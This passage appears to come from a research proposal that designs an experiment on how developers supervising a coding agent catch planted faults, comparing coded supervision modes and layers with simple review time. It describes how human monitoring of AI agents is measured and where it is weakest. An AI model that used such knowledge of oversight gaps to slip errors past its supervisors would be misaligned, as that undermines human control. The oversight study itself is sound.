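The main question is whether control modes or layers predict which faults people will catch, and whether they do so better than review time, which is much easier to collect. A suitable experiment might have 60 experienced developers supervise the same coding agent in four 75-minute sessions, two of them with a tight deadline. The sessions would contain zero, one, two and three planted faults, in random order so that developers couldn't guess how many were left. Each developer would face six faults, for a total of 360.

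Half of the faults should be visible in a single command or output, like the text to real patients. The other half should show up only when someone compares the work with the goal, such as a reminder system that works but leaves out patients who booked by phone. The theory makes the testable prediction that activity on the upper layers will help people catch the second kind much more than the first.

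Faults would appear at minute 15, 35 or 55. Two raters would code only the 15 minutes before each fault, so that the outcome doesn't influence their ratings. They would also code 120 stretches that no fault followed, without knowing which stretches came before a fault or which developers had the tight deadline. They may guess the deadline from how people work, so someone should check whether they can. Each rater would have 120 hours of recording to code, which is a lot, but many stretches will contain little input.

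Both raters would code everything separately and publish their full tables of codes as they stood before any discussion, with a weighted kappa for the modes and an unweighted kappa for the layers. "No evidence" would count as a code, but the weighted kappa would have to leave it out. If the kappas were below about 0.6, a common but arbitrary cut-off, the study should report that the measures aren't reliable enough yet and draw no stronger conclusions from the rest of its results.

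The researchers would use the log to measure review time, counting how many of those same 15 minutes the developer spent with the agent's work open and active on her screen. They wouldn't count time after the fault, because it includes repairs. They would build one model that predicts catches from review time, the deadline and the developer's experience, and a second that adds the modes and layers. They would fit both models on 40 of the developers and test them on the other 20, then rotate the groups until they had predicted every developer's results from other developers' data. They would also count how often each developer rejected sound work, to distinguish skill at spotting faults from a general tendency to reject the agent's work.

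If the six results from each of the sixty developers are moderately correlated (0.2), the 360 faults carry about as much information as 180 independent ones. If these are split evenly between forward-looking and reactive modes, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in catch rates of about 20 percentage points, but would usually miss a difference of five points. Analyzing only one of the two kinds of fault would halve the data.

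Researchers could also ask half of the developers the random questions about what the agent is doing. Comparing how many faults each half caught would show whether the questions themselves make people more alert. The answers might also show which of the developers who were silent before a fault were following the work and which had stopped paying attention. If the silent developers who could answer caught far more faults than those who couldn't, a few questions would be a better measure of supervision than either model, and much cheaper than paying two raters. If review time predicted catches as well as the modes and layers did, companies would have little reason to pay for the coding, because their logs already contain most of the data needed to calculate review time.
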